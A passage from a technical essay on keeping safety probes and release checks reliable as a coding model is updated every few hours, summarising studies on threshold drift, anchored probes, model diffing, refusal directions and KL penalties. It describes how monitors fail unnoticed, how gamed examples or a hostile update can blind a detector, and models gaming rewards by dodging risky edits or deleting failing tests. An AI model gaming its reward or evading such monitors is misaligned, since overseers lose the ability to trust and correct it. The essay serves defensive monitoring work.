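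The 30-degree row of the table above suggests why. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the distance between the groups, more than the 82–86% expected from rotation alone. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUROC, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the contrast with Duan. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. The choice of layer matters too. Tsatsos picked a layer that worked well on the base model, while Duan pooled six fixed layers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes across 16 public model updates. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 at the layer they had selected on the old model, but it fell by as much as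 0.106 at other layers.

Some of the stability may come from the probes responding to a prompt's wording. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. A prompt's wording stays the same when the model changes, so a probe that relies on it should easily keep working after an update. An evasive question may not contain any wording that such a probe could use.

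Live loops use reinforcement learning, and early evidence suggests that fixed monitors may keep working under it. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had moved only about one degree per prompt, compared with 16 to 38 degrees after distillation. Shire and Kim describe another study that followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two open models. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes was already present after the supervised stage. Neither result covers months of training on users' reactions.

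### How a threshold can fail while AUROC holds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when an update adds the same amount to every score. But the alarm threshold stays fixed, so more examples exceed it.

In the two-activation model, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest questions. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15% of them. With 100,000 honest questions a day, false alarms would rise from 1,000 to 15,000 a day, but AUROC would not change.

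Shire and Kim found a real case of almost exactly this size. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the base version of Mistral 7B, then replaced the model with its instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

A weight change can also make a fixed monitor miss more harmful prompts. Between two versions of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, false alarms almost vanished, but the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms because people can mistake fewer alarms for good news.

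In the first group of tests, mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second group, mostly updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, it doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. The four later training steps of two open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, are probably the closest to the small updates of a model that keeps learning after deployment. These steps changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter.

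The evidence doesn't support scheduling threshold checks by amount of training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and on every dataset the threshold was furthest off after 25 steps. The two safety datasets caused five to seven times as much error as the third, a set of general instructions. They did only one training run per dataset and length, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

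### Measuring and resetting the threshold

An operator can detect most threshold failures with stored honest examples and no new labels. The simplest check runs those examples through the new checkpoint and counts how many pass the old threshold. Shire and Kim also estimated the rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the examples' scores:

estimated false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

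where *T* is the threshold and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.33, the rate is 1%. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the estimate becomes 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it becomes 6.4%, so an operator who tracks only the average score would underestimate the damage.

The estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and did not flag 90% of the others. Direct counting did about as well. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

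The fix is to choose a new threshold using the same stored examples. With 1,000 benign prompts, this brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target on average, but detection did not always recover. On the updated Mistral model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

This step is still needed after realigning the activations. With one kind of matrix, Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case they tried, although AUROC held up well. A repair that succeeds by Duan's standard can therefore leave a monitor that raises too many or too few alarms.

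Resetting the threshold requires very clean examples. With a target false-positive rate of 1% and a set of 1,000 examples, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If harmful prompts take the top ten places, the threshold rises above the score of every benign prompt. In the tests, this cut detection to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Shire and Kim chose the highest-scoring harmful prompts to imitate an attacker, and accidental contamination would probably do less damage. But gamed examples should score high on any probe that detects gaming well. Finding no gaming in 300 random episodes only limits contamination to about 1%, which does not rule out ten gamed examples in 1,000.

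Contamination matters less when the target false-alarm rate is higher. At 5%, the threshold is near the fiftieth-highest score, so ten gamed examples at the top would lower the false-alarm rate among honest examples only to about 4%.

Shire and Kim also tested a threshold that follows live traffic by staying at the same rank among all incoming scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to 21–32%, compared with 35–72% for a threshold reset on stored benign prompts.

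### Measuring angles to fixed examples

Relative representations try to make a probe indifferent to rotation. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm describe each new example by its angles to a set of 300 or 600 stored examples called anchors. For activations *x* and an anchor's activations *a*, the angle is

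arccos(*x* · *a* / (|*x*| |*a*|))

The researchers first join the activations from all layers into one long list, so nobody has to choose a layer. They then measure the angles, and the probe reads the list of angles instead of the raw activations.

Suppose a question has activations (1, 0) and two anchors are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The angles between the question and the anchors are 53 and 90 degrees. If an update rotates all three points by 30 degrees, both angles stay the same and the probe gives the same score. If an update instead shifts all three points by (1, 1), the angles change to 22 and 37 degrees. An anchored probe therefore still needs a threshold check after each update.

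To test anchored probes on updated models, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on examples of refusals. Standard probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, according to Shire and Kim's summary of the results, and the anchored probes lost less. On an unchanged model, anchored probes were slightly less accurate than standard ones, scoring 94.9 and 87.5 on two sets of safety prompts, compared with 96.5 and 88.6.

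They also tried moving probes between models that different companies had trained separately. Anchored probes worked well when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but standard probes performed at chance, even though the two models' activations are the same size. Two checkpoints of one model should be an easier case.

Anchored probes can still fail without warning. One that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 52.4 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 78.5, so the information was present but the old decision rule did not fit it. The failure was visible only when the probe was tested on labelled cases from the new model.

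Anchors are practical for a live loop because they need no labels. Bakker and Louizos usually record them at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so an operator can run the same anchors through each new checkpoint without anyone reviewing new answers.

### A collapse caused by artificial noise

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the AUROC of a fixed toxicity classifier fell from 85% to 50% after what they describe as a 2% perturbation. They created the perturbation by adding artificial noise to a model's embeddings (the activations that summarise a text), not by updating the model.

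The "2%" figure also understates the noise. In the main version, each embedding has a length of 1, and each of its 896 coordinates gets random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper gives the angle as one degree.

Tsatsos found turns of a similar size with almost no loss of AUROC. The difference may depend on how the examples move. An update that moves all examples together keeps the two groups separate, but noise that varies between examples makes the groups overlap, and refitting the probe can't undo that. Duan recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that real fine-tuning mostly moves examples together. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may produce different drift from the kind they studied.

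They also report that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe text harder to separate, but their base model has 0.6 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned model has 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. Shire and Kim compared versions of the same size and found that refitted probes did slightly better after instruction tuning.

The noise experiment does suggest that a monitor's confidence is a poor sign of whether it still works. By the time the classifier had dropped to chance, its average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73.

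### When monitor scores feed into training

A working monitor's score looks like a useful addition to the reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. The paper defines three kinds of probe: a frozen probe, which stays unchanged; a continuously updated probe, which is trained a little further after each change to the model; and a retrained probe, which is trained from scratch each time. The main results compare the first two.

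With a frozen probe, training reached its target and the probe detected no remaining problem, but the models stayed about as harmful as they had been early in training, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuously updating the probes reduced harmful behaviour substantially. It also raised a reasoning model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a group of them, without making the model less useful.

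The researchers then fitted new probes to the models trained with continuously updated probes. The new probes reached AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training, and 0.98–0.99 for honesty. So training on a monitor's score didn't destroy the information a monitor needs, at least over these short runs. New probes could also detect harmfulness in models trained against frozen probes.

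A low probe score did not guarantee a good answer, even with continuous updating. The models rarely refused harmful requests outright, and a large share of their responses was disrupted text. In a live loop, users' reactions may also reward the behaviour that the probe penalises, a problem the experiment did not have. An operator who includes a probe's score in the reward should evaluate the result with a separate probe and with labelled behaviour.

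### A routine for each checkpoint

These findings suggest the following order of work before an operator relies on an old monitor:

1. Run the anchors and the stored test examples through the new checkpoint, and record their activations.
2. Score labelled cases of honest and gamed behaviour, with a separate result for each kind of gaming.
3. Count false alarms among the honest cases, and reset the threshold if the rate has moved.
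4. Measure detection at the new threshold. If it has fallen too far, realign or refit the probe, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

It matters to report results separately for each kind of harm, because an average can hide a monitor's failure on one of them. Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update could reduce detection of one kind of harm while AUROC and the estimated false-alarm rate both looked normal. The change was visible when the monitor was tested on labelled examples of that harm.

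The size of the test set limits what the routine can detect. With 1,000 honest examples, a 1% false-alarm rate produces ten alarms on average, but the count can vary by chance from about 4 to 16. The test would therefore usually reveal a doubling of the rate, but not a rise of a fifth. With 100 confirmed dodges and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rate can be off by 8 percentage points either way. The operator should compare each checkpoint's results with January's, because comparing them only with the previous checkpoint's would miss gradual change. Realignment should also use January as the reference. Fitting one matrix directly between March and January avoids accumulating the errors of 300 successive fits, and requires only January's stored activations on the shared prompts.

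Refitting is harder for gaming than it appears from these studies, because most of them monitor prompts. A harmful request remains harmful whichever model reads it, so the old labels stay valid. But a label such as "evasive question" describes what a particular checkpoint did, so refitting on the March model's behaviour requires new trusted labels. Reusing January's labelled answers avoids that work, but the refitted probe may then miss forms of gaming that only the March model produces.

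No study here measured how far a safety monitor drifts over hundreds of updates. The drift depends heavily on whether the updates push in the same direction. If each of 300 updates turned the probe's direction by 0.2 degrees in the same direction, the total would be 60 degrees, enough for the probe to miss half the evasive questions in the two-activation model. If each turn went in a random direction, the total would be only about 3.5 degrees. Training on a steady reward could plausibly produce either pattern or something in between.

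*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes over the longest stretch of training in this evidence. The probes predicted whether a model would answer benchmark questions correctly. One fitted after 400,000 steps of initial training still had an AUROC of 0.74 more than two million steps later. Another type of probe, which adjusted the model's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Some signals can evidently last through a great deal of training, but these probes predicted correctness during initial training. An AUROC of 0.74 would also be too low for an alarm that reviewers have to act on.

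## Checking and limiting each update before release

Besides using a monitor to score individual outputs, an operator can compare each new checkpoint with the old one before releasing it. Cursor's release test compares benchmark scores, but a model can change in ways the benchmarks don't measure while its scores stay the same. Other checks range from counting changed decisions, which takes minutes, to proving that a property holds throughout a region of weight space.

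### Counting changed decisions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for systems whose outcomes fall into a few types, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* chooses for request *x*. The operator runs a fixed set of requests through both versions and counts how often their outcome types differ.

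Suppose the coding assistant gets 1,000 test requests, and its outcomes are edits, clarifying questions and refusals.

| Old version's outcome | New version edits | New version asks | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 edits | 784 | 14 | 2 |
| 150 questions | 9 | 141 | 0 |
| 50 refusals | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The versions disagree on 25 requests, so *D* is 2.5%. This is hard to see in the totals, because edits fall only from 800 to 793. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each pair of answers can read all 25 pairs in 50 minutes, starting with the 14 edits that turned into questions. Some of those changes may be improvements, since the old edits could have been reckless. Abbas and colleagues intend *D* only for finding requests that need inspection.

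A model that samples its answers will also sometimes answer the same request differently on different runs. If it's equally likely to edit or ask on 40 of the 1,000 requests, two runs of the same checkpoint will differ on about 20 of them. The operator should therefore run the old version twice and compare *D* with how often those two runs differ.

The bigger weakness is that *D* does not measure what an answer contains. Suppose the old version fixed a bug in response to one request, and the new version deletes the failing test. Both outcomes are edits, so the request adds nothing to *D*. The same happens if the old version asked a necessary question and the new version asks an evasive one. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also scoring correctness, on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiments.

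Correctness scores cover only the failures that someone thought to score. To look more widely, another language model can read both versions' answers and describe any systematic differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that an improved version of this method performed about as well as one that compares internal features, and usually found more abstract differences. Comparing answers this way should fit easily into five hours. It could also find gaming that nobody had named, if the requests provoke it and the difference is visible in the text.

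### Comparing the features inside two checkpoints

Model diffing means finding systematic differences between two models. Comparing their internals takes more work than comparing their outputs, but is worthwhile if it finds changes that the outputs don't show. One common tool is the crosscoder, a small network that learns a single list of features for both models. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as "this request is ambiguous".

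To fit a crosscoder, an engineer runs the same text through both checkpoints and records pairs of activations, *a*₁ from the old model and *a*₂ from the new one. The crosscoder turns each pair into a list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild both sets of activations from it:

*a*₁ ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*₁ⱼ and *a*₂ ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*₂ⱼ

Each feature *j* has one strength but two directions, *d*₁ⱼ for the old model and *d*₂ⱼ for the new. The engineer reads the differences from these directions:

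- If both have similar lengths, the two models share the feature.
- If *d*₁ⱼ is close to zero and *d*₂ⱼ is not, the feature has appeared. The reverse means that it has vanished.
- If both are long but point in different directions, the feature may have changed its role, or the model may simply have rotated it.

For example, a feature for ambiguous requests might have lengths of 1.0 in January and 0.9 in March, while a feature that is strong just before the assistant avoids a risky edit has lengths of 0.05 and 0.8. The second changed far more, so it is worth investigating. To test whether it affects behavior, the engineer steers the March model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, then checks whether the model asks more questions.

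Early crosscoders falsely identified many differences between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that many features that seemed to exist in a chat model but not its base model came from the L1 penalty, a training term that grows with the size of active features. The penalty could shrink a useful base-model direction to zero, which made a shared feature look new. It could also cause the crosscoder to represent one shared feature as two, one for each model. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely removed both errors.

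Ordinary training also causes false differences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the direction of a feature keeps drifting for a while after its meaning has settled. In a comparison, that drift can look like a change in what the model computes.

Narrow updates pose the opposite problem, because a crosscoder uses most of its capacity on what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some capacity for features that differ and trains that capacity on the difference between the models' activations. The researchers tested it on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow, known behaviour. They counted a success when the method recovered a relevant feature and steering confirmed it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the next best crosscoder on six.

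That's a strong result for finding a planted change, but a five-hour update is probably much subtler than these fine-tunings, and nobody knows in advance which feature to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. Collecting that many in five hours would mean running about 5,600 tokens a second through each checkpoint, and would leave no time to fit the crosscoder or read its features. A large company could manage the computation, but its reviewers would struggle to interpret a new list of features almost five times a day. Comparing January's checkpoint with the current one once a week seems more practical, and gives a gradual change time to become large enough to detect.

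The choice of text affects whether model diffing can reveal unknown gaming. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used an equal mix of web pages and logged chats. A coding assistant that avoids risky edits would rarely show this behavior on web pages, so its operator should use live coding traffic.

An engineer can also use features to analyze the reward. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and breaks its score for a response into contributions from separate features. If a feature for "made no edit" contributed a large positive amount, a reviewer would have found the model's incentive to avoid making edits as well as its habit of doing so.

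### Testing whether refusal mechanisms survive

An operator who already knows which mechanism matters could skip the full comparison and check only that mechanism after each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes this for refusal. It argues that if 50 features implement a model's refusals, checking those 50 takes less work than sampling an endless range of harmful prompts. It also hopes that a mechanism will weaken visibly before the model's behaviour changes. It says mature tools for this don't exist yet.

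The closest trial is by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. After each task they did the following:

1. They averaged the model's activations on 112 harmful prompts and on 112 harmless ones, and took the difference as the "refusal direction".
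2. They measured its cosine similarity to the original model's direction, where 1 means that the two point the same way.
3. They removed the direction from the model's activations while it answered 60 other harmful prompts, and counted how many refusals disappeared.

The experiment compared plain fine-tuning with two ways of mixing in 500 stored safety examples. One trained the model on supplied safe answers, and the other trained it to match the original model's output scores on those examples. The table gives results after the third task, averaged over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model carried out.

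| Model and training | Similarity to original direction | Refusals lost when the direction is removed | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 69% | 5.8% |
| Llama, plain | 0.891 | 65% | 38.3% |
| Llama, safe answers | 0.827 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Llama, matching the original | 0.995 | 71% | 4.9% |
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 42% | 52.1% |
| Mistral, plain | 0.737 | None (refusals rose) | 69.6% |
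| Mistral, safe answers | 0.718 | 19% | 1.0% |
| Mistral, matching the original | 0.976 | 32% | 46.7% |

The test gives the wrong answer in both directions on Llama. After plain fine-tuning, refusals depended on the direction almost as much as before, so the mechanism seemed intact, yet harmful compliance had risen more than sixfold. After training on safe answers, the old mechanism seemed to have gone, but the model complied with almost no harmful requests. On Mistral, two kinds of training rotated the direction by similar amounts and had opposite effects on safety. (Training on safe answers had its own cost. Mistral went from refusing 13% of a set of harmless but alarming requests to refusing 66%.)

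One likely reason is that a model can refuse in several ways. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a training method that produced multiple refusal directions in each model. In each final model, adding any one of four to six directions from different stages of training still made the model refuse a substantial share of harmless prompts. A check that tracks only one direction can therefore miss a shift to the others.

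Fine-tuning can also shift the layer and the position in the text at which researchers find the refusal direction, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured at a fixed layer and position, so part of their result may come from measuring in the wrong place. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal circuits, the sets of components that work together to produce a refusal, across the first checkpoints of a model's safety training. Overlap between consecutive checkpoints fell from 1.00 to 0.78. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.78 means that about an eighth of the components have changed. This happened during training meant to strengthen refusal, so a changed circuit isn't evidence of harm.

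Barez and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which different components can take over an algorithm while the algorithm persists. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, found that refusal weakened as fine-tuning distorted its internal representation, and that protecting the representation during training improved safety in several model families. Preserving the mechanism may therefore well help to preserve refusal, but checking that it is preserved is not a reliable release test, because a model can pass and still be less safe.

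The test is also harder to apply to gaming because nobody has identified a mechanism that keeps a model from gaming its reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained models on coding problems by reinforcement learning, with and without an opportunity to hack the reward. In both cases, three concept directions used to study the hacking stayed almost identical to the original model's (similarity of at least 0.99). A release test based on those directions would have passed the model trained with access to the hack.

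The procedure needs only a few hundred prompts, so it is fast enough to run on every checkpoint. I expect it to be most useful for deciding where to look after behaviour has changed. To find out whether the model still refuses, the operator has to run a behavioural test.

### Screening the training data

An operator can also try to stop a harmful update before computing it, by removing the examples that would cause it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether the size of an example's gradient predicts the damage:

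*G* = ‖∇θ *L*(*x*, *y*; θ)‖

Here *L* is the loss of the model with weights θ on the target answer *y* to prompt *x*. A large *G* means the example pushes the weights to change a lot during training. The researchers took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, used different methods to select sets of 3,000, and fine-tuned two models on each set. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

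| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The worst examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, which differ sharply from the long answers these models normally give. Their content was not harmful. Choosing the smallest gradients preserved safety slightly better than choosing the median ones, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

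The full method first drops examples whose loss is unusually high or low, which leaves about 68%. It then computes gradients for the rest and keeps the fifth of the batch closest to the median. After Qwen3 4B learned four tasks in a row this way, 6.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.6% without selection. Computing a gradient for each candidate adds about as much compute as training on it, so the method could fit into a five-hour loop. Discarding four-fifths of the data would be a bigger drawback, because the loop needs fresh data from each checkpoint.

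It is doubtful that the filter would stop gaming. A response that the model is already likely to give has a small gradient, because training has less to change. In a simple model that chooses between editing and dodging, the gradient of a dodge at a fixed reward is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of dodging. This factor falls from 0.99 when the model dodges 1% of the time to 0.4 when it dodges 60% of the time. The filter might therefore remove the first few dodges but let later ones through once dodging has become a habit.

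Filters can also cause gaming, as Cursor's did with Composer's broken tool calls. A gradient filter that removed failed edits more often than evasive questions would create a similar incentive. Operators should therefore check how removal rates differ between types of response.

A different kind of screen scores the data along a direction in the model's activations that represents some trait, such as flattery. It compares the average score of the dataset's answers with that of the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset scores higher, training on it should push the model towards the trait.

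Comparing the trait's average score in the training data with its average in the model's own answers doesn't work directly in a live loop, because the current model wrote the answers in the data and the two averages are the same. Training shifts the model toward the answers that earned more reward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses score high on a dodging direction and earn an average reward of 0.60, while the other 900 earn 0.50. The dodging responses beat the overall average of 0.51, so training will make dodging more common, even though the batch contains no more dodging than the model already does. The operator should therefore check whether responses that earn more reward also score higher on the trait.

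In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a direction found in the original model still gave valid readings after reinforcement learning. That stability made directions useless as a release test, but it helps with labeling episodes. The researchers also used a "shortcut" direction to score individual attempts at coding problems. This evidence supports using directions to label episodes, but it doesn't establish that the labels predict what the next checkpoint will learn. A new kind of gaming also might not have a direction with which to score it.

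*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds a gate to reinforcement learning that explicitly predicts how training on an experience would change the model's behaviour, scores the predicted behaviour and rejects the experience if the score is worse. The tests used seven small tasks, such as moving boxes. In five of them, training with a frozen reward model and no gate did as well as training on the true objective. The gate helped when the reward model contained errors, and in one task removing the gate led to hacking. When the forecast was too weak to capture the change in behaviour, the gate slowed hacking but didn't prevent it. Predicting the effect of a single episode on a trillion-parameter model would take far too long for a five-hour loop.

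The effect of data also depends on what the model learned before. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, harmful compliance rose to 10.4% after Llama was trained on science questions first, but ended at 47.7% on average when the science questions came last. An operator therefore can't assume that a dataset cleared for one checkpoint will be safe for every later one.

### Penalising distance from a reference model

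Training can also include a charge for moving away from a reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

maximise E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π(·|*x*) ‖ π_ref(·|*x*)) ]

The model π gives response *y* to request *x* and receives reward *r*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the model and the reference distribute probability over possible responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model is more likely to exploit errors in the reward.

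The model maximizes this objective by multiplying the reference's probability for each response by e^(*r*/β), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose January's model dodges 1% of risky edits, a dodge earns 0.1 more reward than an edit, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of a dodge by e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the share rises to 1.1%. If January's model remains the reference, the share stays at 1.1% however long training continues.

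Developers often replace the reference model, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, but can be an earlier checkpoint from the same training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets it to a recent version, because the penalty otherwise grows until the model almost stops learning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also resets it, after a fixed number of steps each time.

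Each reset lets the model multiply the odds again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in round *i* the optimum is the same as under a penalty of β/*i* against the first reference, provided the earlier rounds reached their own optima. In the example, the share of dodges changes like this:

| Rounds of training | January's model stays the reference | Previous checkpoint becomes the reference |
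|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 60% |

At Composer's fastest pace, 50 rounds take about ten days. A real five-hour round would probably end before reaching its optimum, so the rise would be slower. The penalty would give little warning because the divergence between consecutive checkpoints never exceeds about 0.00125 in this example, even though the divergence from January's model reaches 2.1 by round 50. This is a form of creep, which the next section covers.

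Limits built into common training algorithms have the same weakness. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set ratio at each step. PPO measures that ratio against the previous version of the model, so it restrains the change at each step but not the total change over many steps.

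Resetting the reference can still be worthwhile. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that in its experiments, resetting worked better than keeping the first reference and gradually lowering β. The researchers suggest that a recent reference keeps the model in a region where the reward is still accurate. Dropping the penalty altogether can be worse. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when the penalty was removed from the training of a trillion-parameter model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed and its reward eventually crashed. A sensible compromise is to train with a moving reference and separately measure each checkpoint's divergence from January's model.

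That measurement could also serve as a release limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating them if they go beyond it. Measuring the distance on stored requests takes little time and doesn't require a list of known types of gaming. But an average over all requests can hide a serious change. If risky edits make up 1% of requests, a divergence of 2.1 on them adds only 0.021 to the average. A slight change of style that adds 0.001 per word would raise the average by 0.5 if every response were 500 words long. The operator should therefore set a separate limit for each type of request, but can only do so for types that someone has thought to separate.

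### Certified regions of weight space

Penalties discourage changes to a model but don't rule any out. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a region around the current weights in which every model meets a stated requirement. An update can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the new weights stay inside the region.

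The simplest region is a box that gives each weight a permitted interval. If a weight is 0.50, its interval is 0.48 to 0.53 and an update proposes 0.55, the method sets it to 0.53. This step takes almost no time. Finding a useful box takes longer:

1. The operator chooses a property, such as the error rate on an existing task, and its highest acceptable value δ.
2. An algorithm widens the intervals while estimating the worst error that any weights in the box could produce.
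3. A final calculation certifies the finished box. It costs at most about four times as much as running the model normally on the same examples.

The estimate comes from interval arithmetic. If a weight lies between 0.48 and 0.53 and its input is 2, its contribution lies between 0.96 and 1.06. The method passes such ranges through the whole network. The final range always contains the true answer, but it can be much too wide. If a network adds that contribution and then subtracts it, the result is zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.10 to 0.10. This overestimate grows with the depth and width of the network. In a deep model, the permitted intervals in the early layers can become so narrow that the weights there can barely change.

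Sampling adds a margin of its own. For a property between 0 and 1, tested on *N* independent examples, the worst error measured on the examples has to be below δ by at least

√(ln(1/α) / 2*N*)

where α is the accepted chance of a false certificate. With 1,000 examples and α at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the operator needs a worst case of 6.1% or less on the sample. Ten thousand examples reduce the margin to 1.2 points. The examples must be random draws from the task, so an operator can't substitute a hand-picked set of difficult cases.

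The experiments used models much smaller than a commercial coding model. They included a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, an image classifier in which only the last layer kept learning after the first task, and tests on hate-speech detection and the sentiment of reviews in several languages. The method was competitive with standard ways of preventing forgetting on the digit tasks, and it gave guarantees that those methods lack. The experiments give no evidence that it could yet certify a useful region for a trillion-parameter model whose weights all change every five hours. If someone found such a region, enforcing it would fit easily into the five-hour update cycle.

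"Provably safe" here means only that the average of the chosen property, over the chosen distribution of examples, stays within δ after any permitted update, even if an attacker picks the training data. The guarantee does not cover new tasks, requests unlike the test distribution, or properties that nobody specified.

A limit on the average error rate also allows failures to be concentrated in one type of request. Suppose the certified limit is 10%, the current error rate is 4%, and risky edits are 5% of requests. If the model went from handling every risky edit correctly to failing all of them, the overall error rate would rise to 9%, still within the certified limit.

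The choice of which property to certify matters even more for gaming. If an operator certified that Composer's edits would survive in users' codebases at a certain rate, a model could comfortably meet that rate by avoiding risky edits. The operator would then have a correct proof about the same measure the model was gaming.

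## Deciding when to renew the baseline

Even if every update passes its release checks, the coding assistant will eventually learn skills that January's trusted set doesn't cover, and these will keep raising false alarms. The operator can then renew the baseline by adding newer examples or replacing old ones with them. Unlike refitting the detector to new weights, renewing the baseline changes which behavior counts as honest.

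Keenan and colleagues' method has no rule for replacing its trusted set, and nobody seems to have tested such a rule on a model that learns from its users. The closest evidence comes from research in medical software and statistics on what to compare a changing product with.

### Five renewal policies

The entries below follow from how each policy works, not from measurements.

| Policy | How gaming could become normal | Useful learning it blocks |
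|---|---|---|
| Never renew | Only through gaming already in January's set | Every skill learned since January keeps raising alarms |
| Renew at every update | Gaming that the detector misses enters within hours | Skills that the old detector filters out |
| Rolling window | Gaming enters as it spreads through recent traffic | Rare skills, which can drop out of the window |
| Renew when a drift test fires | A burst of gaming can fire the test and enter with the renewal | Skills that spread too slowly to fire the test |
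| Renew with verified examples only, and keep the first baseline as a second check | Gaming that fools the verifier enters | Skills that nobody can verify yet |

Never renewing the baseline is less safe than it looks, because false alarms increase as the model learns new behaviour. When reviewers can't keep up, someone raises the alarm threshold until the queue is manageable. This has much the same effect as adding the new behaviour, including any gaming, to the baseline without checking it.

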